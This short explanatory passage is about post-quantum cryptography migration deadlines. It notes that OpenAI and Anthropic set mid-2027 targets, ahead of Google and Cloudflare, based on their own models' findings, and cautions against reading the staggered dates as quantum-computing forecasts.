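Post-quantum cryptography replaces the old methods whether the attacker has a quantum computer or a better mathematical technique, which makes later deadlines harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, about two years ahead of Google and Cloudflare. They chose that date because of what their own models had found, but someone comparing 2035, 2029 and 2027 could easily read the dates as forecasts that quantum computers will arrive steadily sooner.
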